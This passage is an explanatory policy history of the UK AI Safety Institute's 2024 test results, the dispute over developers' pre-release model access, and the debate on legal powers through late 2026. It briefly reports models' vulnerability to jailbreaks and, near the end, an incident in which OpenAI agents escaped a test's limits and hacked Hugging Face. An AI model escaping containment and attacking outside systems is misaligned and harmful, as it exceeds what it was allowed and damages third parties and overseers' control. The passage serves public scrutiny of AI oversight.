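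## How the findings were received and the dispute over access to models

### The press coverage

Most headlines on 20 and 21 May 2024 were about jailbreaks or the San Francisco office, which the government had made the main subject of its press release. CNBC also led with the office. Its story, which NBC10 Boston ran as *Britain expands AI Safety Institute to San Francisco* (2024), noted that Britain had faced criticism for having no formal AI rules while the EU was close to adopting its AI Act.

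Some coverage misreported the safeguards test. CNBC wrote that all the models AISI tested were highly vulnerable to jailbreaks, and several outlets said all five had failed. AISI had published safeguards results for only four models, leaving out Yellow, though its phrase "all tested LLMs" made the mistake easy to make. Yellow would probably have failed too, given AISI's later results.

CNBC also repeated the government's statement that several models had PhD-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but left out AISI's warning that a model can answer science questions well and still be little use to a criminal.

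The CNBC story includes no comment from any developer, and no developer appears to have responded publicly to the findings. Developers had little reason to respond, since AISI had not said whose models it had tested.

### The choice not to name the models

AISI did not name the models it tested, which made the results less useful to the public. A school or company choosing a chatbot would want to know which one was Green, the model that most readily answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Outside researchers could not repeat the tests on the same models, and nobody could check later whether a developer had fixed the problem. Anonymity also made it hard to hold anyone to account for a model's results, although DSIT's founding paper for AISI had said that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations".

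However, AISI gave each developer the detailed findings for its own model, so the companies that could fix the weaknesses knew about them. The government had also reserved the right to withhold findings. A minister told Parliament on 9 May 2024 that AISI would publish its findings where appropriate, after considering proprietary, sensitive and national security information (Camrose (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

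AISI most likely kept the models anonymous because it depended on the companies' goodwill. It could test public models without permission, but it needed developers to give it early access to new ones, and embarrassing them in its first publication would have put that access at risk. Security is a weaker explanation, because AISI could have named the models without publishing the jailbreaks.

Keeping the models anonymous was defensible for a first exercise, but probably not necessary for long. Six months later AISI published results for a named model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and companies continued to give the institute access. They may have agreed to the publication in advance, which would make it a weaker test of their willingness to cooperate.

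According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked AISI to name the models it had tested before release, summarise the results and disclose whether it had requested any changes.

### What the companies had promised

In the fourth report, Hogarth mentioned only one pre-release test, which the Chancellor had already announced in the Budget. Hogarth added that AISI had seen "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing, but did not name them (AI Security Institute).

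Politico had published a less flattering account that spring. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised it in its newsletter, writing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with AISI before release and that only London-based Google DeepMind had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful public language model, without giving AISI any time to test it.

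The companies gave different explanations. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules. People at other labs worried about leaks of intellectual property and delays to their launches.

It is unclear whether any of this broke a promise, because nobody published the text of an agreement. The accounts of what the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park also differ:

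| Account | Companies listed | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak in November 2023, according to an article quoted in comments on the newsletter | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | To "deepen" the access they already gave the taskforce |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, May 2024 | Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic | To give AISI their latest models before release |
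| Hogarth, May 2024 | Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and others | To collaborate on safety evaluations |

Hogarth's version is the loosest, and a company could satisfy it without handing over an unreleased model. One reader of the newsletter doubted that the companies had made any specific commitment. Another thought there had probably been a verbal agreement and that the labs had broken its spirit, since none denied making one when Politico asked. The second view seems more likely, because Sunak had announced that companies and governments would test new models together "before they are released", and there is no sign that any company corrected him.

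Hogarth's statement about "real engagement" and Politico's report can both be true, although his wording suggests wider access than Politico described. Access to one Google DeepMind model would fit both accounts, and "engagement" could include talks that had not yet led to a test. Hogarth gave no names or numbers, so his statement is weak evidence that Politico was wrong.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

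The fullest criticism of AISI's approach was *Safety first?* (2024), published by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. It came out on 17 May, three days before Hogarth's report, so it was not a reply to the report or to the test results. *Safety first?* drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluations. It said that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the early access it had asked for, but attributed this to "recent reporting", so it is probably not independent confirmation of Politico's story.

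The complaint went beyond access. A tester with early access usually just sends prompts to the model and cannot look at its training data. The developer can also change the model after testing. Small changes can alter its behaviour unpredictably and may undo its safety features, so AISI could approve of one version while the public used another.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's most basic objection was that safety depends on how people use a system. Regulators know fairly well how people will use a drug or an aircraft engine, but testers can't know this about a general-purpose model because other companies will build many products on it. Testing the model therefore reveals very little about the safety of each product. Hogarth partly agreed, but his remedy was the resilience research programme, while the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries and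 test real products.

It also wanted new laws that would let AISI and the regulators demand models, training data and documentation, and block releases that looked too unsafe. The institute compared the existing system to one in which a drug company sets the standards for its own trials and the regulator cannot refuse approval. It estimated that an established safety regulator typically costs more than £100 million a year, and suggested that industry fees might help pay for one. AISI's present funding is well below that amount.

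There is some tension in this argument, because if tests of a model reveal little about whether products are safe, an agency that relies on them to block releases will block some that are safe and allow some that aren't. Testing products in context would help, but it would be slow, and most products don't exist when a model comes out. A British veto also wouldn't stop a company from releasing a model abroad, where criminals could use it against people in Britain.

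These problems matter much less for the power to demand access. AISI can learn from testing a model without a reliable pass mark, and it can't improve its tests without models to test. The case for compulsory access was therefore stronger in May 2024 than the case for a veto.

### The case for waiting and the response from MPs

In the fourth report, Hogarth argued briefly against early legislation. He wrote that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation" in such a fast-moving field, and that policymakers first needed the means to measure the risks. To show the economic stakes, he said the industry was worth more than £3.7 billion a year to the UK and provided over 50,000 jobs. He presented this as the strategy of the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and AISI's tests neither support nor contradict it.

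His argument is stronger against a veto than against compulsory access. AISI's caveats about its results show that it was not ready to decide which models were safe. But a government that wants evidence before it legislates has good reason to make sure its testers can get it.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee addressed access to models in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), its last report before the general election, published on 28 May. The MPs were concerned by "suggestions" that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. They wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and report the developer's reasons, according to Wired-Gov's copy of the committee's announcement, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

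The committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team, as Research Professional News reported. It thought the government was right to work through existing regulators, but said the next government should be ready to legislate if those regulators lacked the powers they needed. It called the £10 million the government had announced for them "clearly insufficient".

The government does not appear to have named companies, although this would have been an easy way to put pressure on them without a new law.

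### Access since 2024

Access improved a good deal after the report. In late 2024 AISI and its US partner tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that Politico had criticised. In October 2025 AISI was working with developers voluntarily and testing models before and after release, according to the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025).

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By then the voluntary system was providing the early access its supporters had promised, at least with the leading American labs.

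It broke down three months later. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked Burnham about it in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An American official said the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave the reason "because they're American companies". Meta's spokesperson had made almost the same argument in 2024.

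Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which it had released only to a group of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal "a big win for the UK".

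AISI probably went without new models for longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, because Anthropic had already held one back when the first report appeared. It is unclear when each company resumed sharing models. OpenAI, at least, seems to be cooperating, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in December with the model's cyber safeguards switched off, which would normally require the developer's help.

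The episode supports the critics' view that voluntary access is fragile, although they had mostly worried about reluctant companies and this time the obstacle was a foreign government. A British law might not have helped much. Anthropic would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and a White House request, and it could have avoided the conflict by not releasing the model in Britain.

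### The debate on legal powers

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 the new government replied to the science committee's report. According to Radmore, in *Government responds on governance of AI*, it agreed that Britain needed a law specifically on AI and repeated its plan to put AISI on a statutory footing. Radmore expected a consultation "shortly".

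Ministers were still promising legislation that summer. On 30 June an MP asked whether the government would make pre-deployment testing compulsory. The minister replied on 8 July that it would "bring forward AI legislation", but she did not commit to compulsory testing in that part of her answer (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). In late August the government was still preparing to begin its consultation, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The Ada Lovelace Institute used the delay to propose five tests for the bill, including whether it would let regulators intervene and how the government could know that a system was safe to release.

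By May 2026 the emphasis had moved to whether voluntary commitments were enough. An MP said they no longer were. The minister answered that existing rules already covered AI at the point of use and that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave the government new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*).

Rules at the point of use do not cover a model that nobody is using yet. This became a problem in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan in September to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what duty companies had to report such incidents (House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). Compulsory testing before release might not have prevented the attack, because it happened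 during the developer's own testing, so the incident is a better argument for rules on containment and reporting.

Supporters of regulation also pointed to how much models had improved. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie conceded that in 2024 the case for binding rules had relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities, but he argued that this changed once Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of new security vulnerabilities.

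Narayan did not commit himself. On 23 September, the day before the White House's request became public, he told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan). A month later, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew.

AISI's leaders added to the pressure in a letter to Burnham dated 29 November (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the leaders warned that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times'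 *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The passages it quotes are about the technology and do not ask for new powers.

Burnham responded the next day with four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But he only asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office). None of the measures he announced would force a company to hand over a model. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety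 during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, though he told MPs that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit that November to act.
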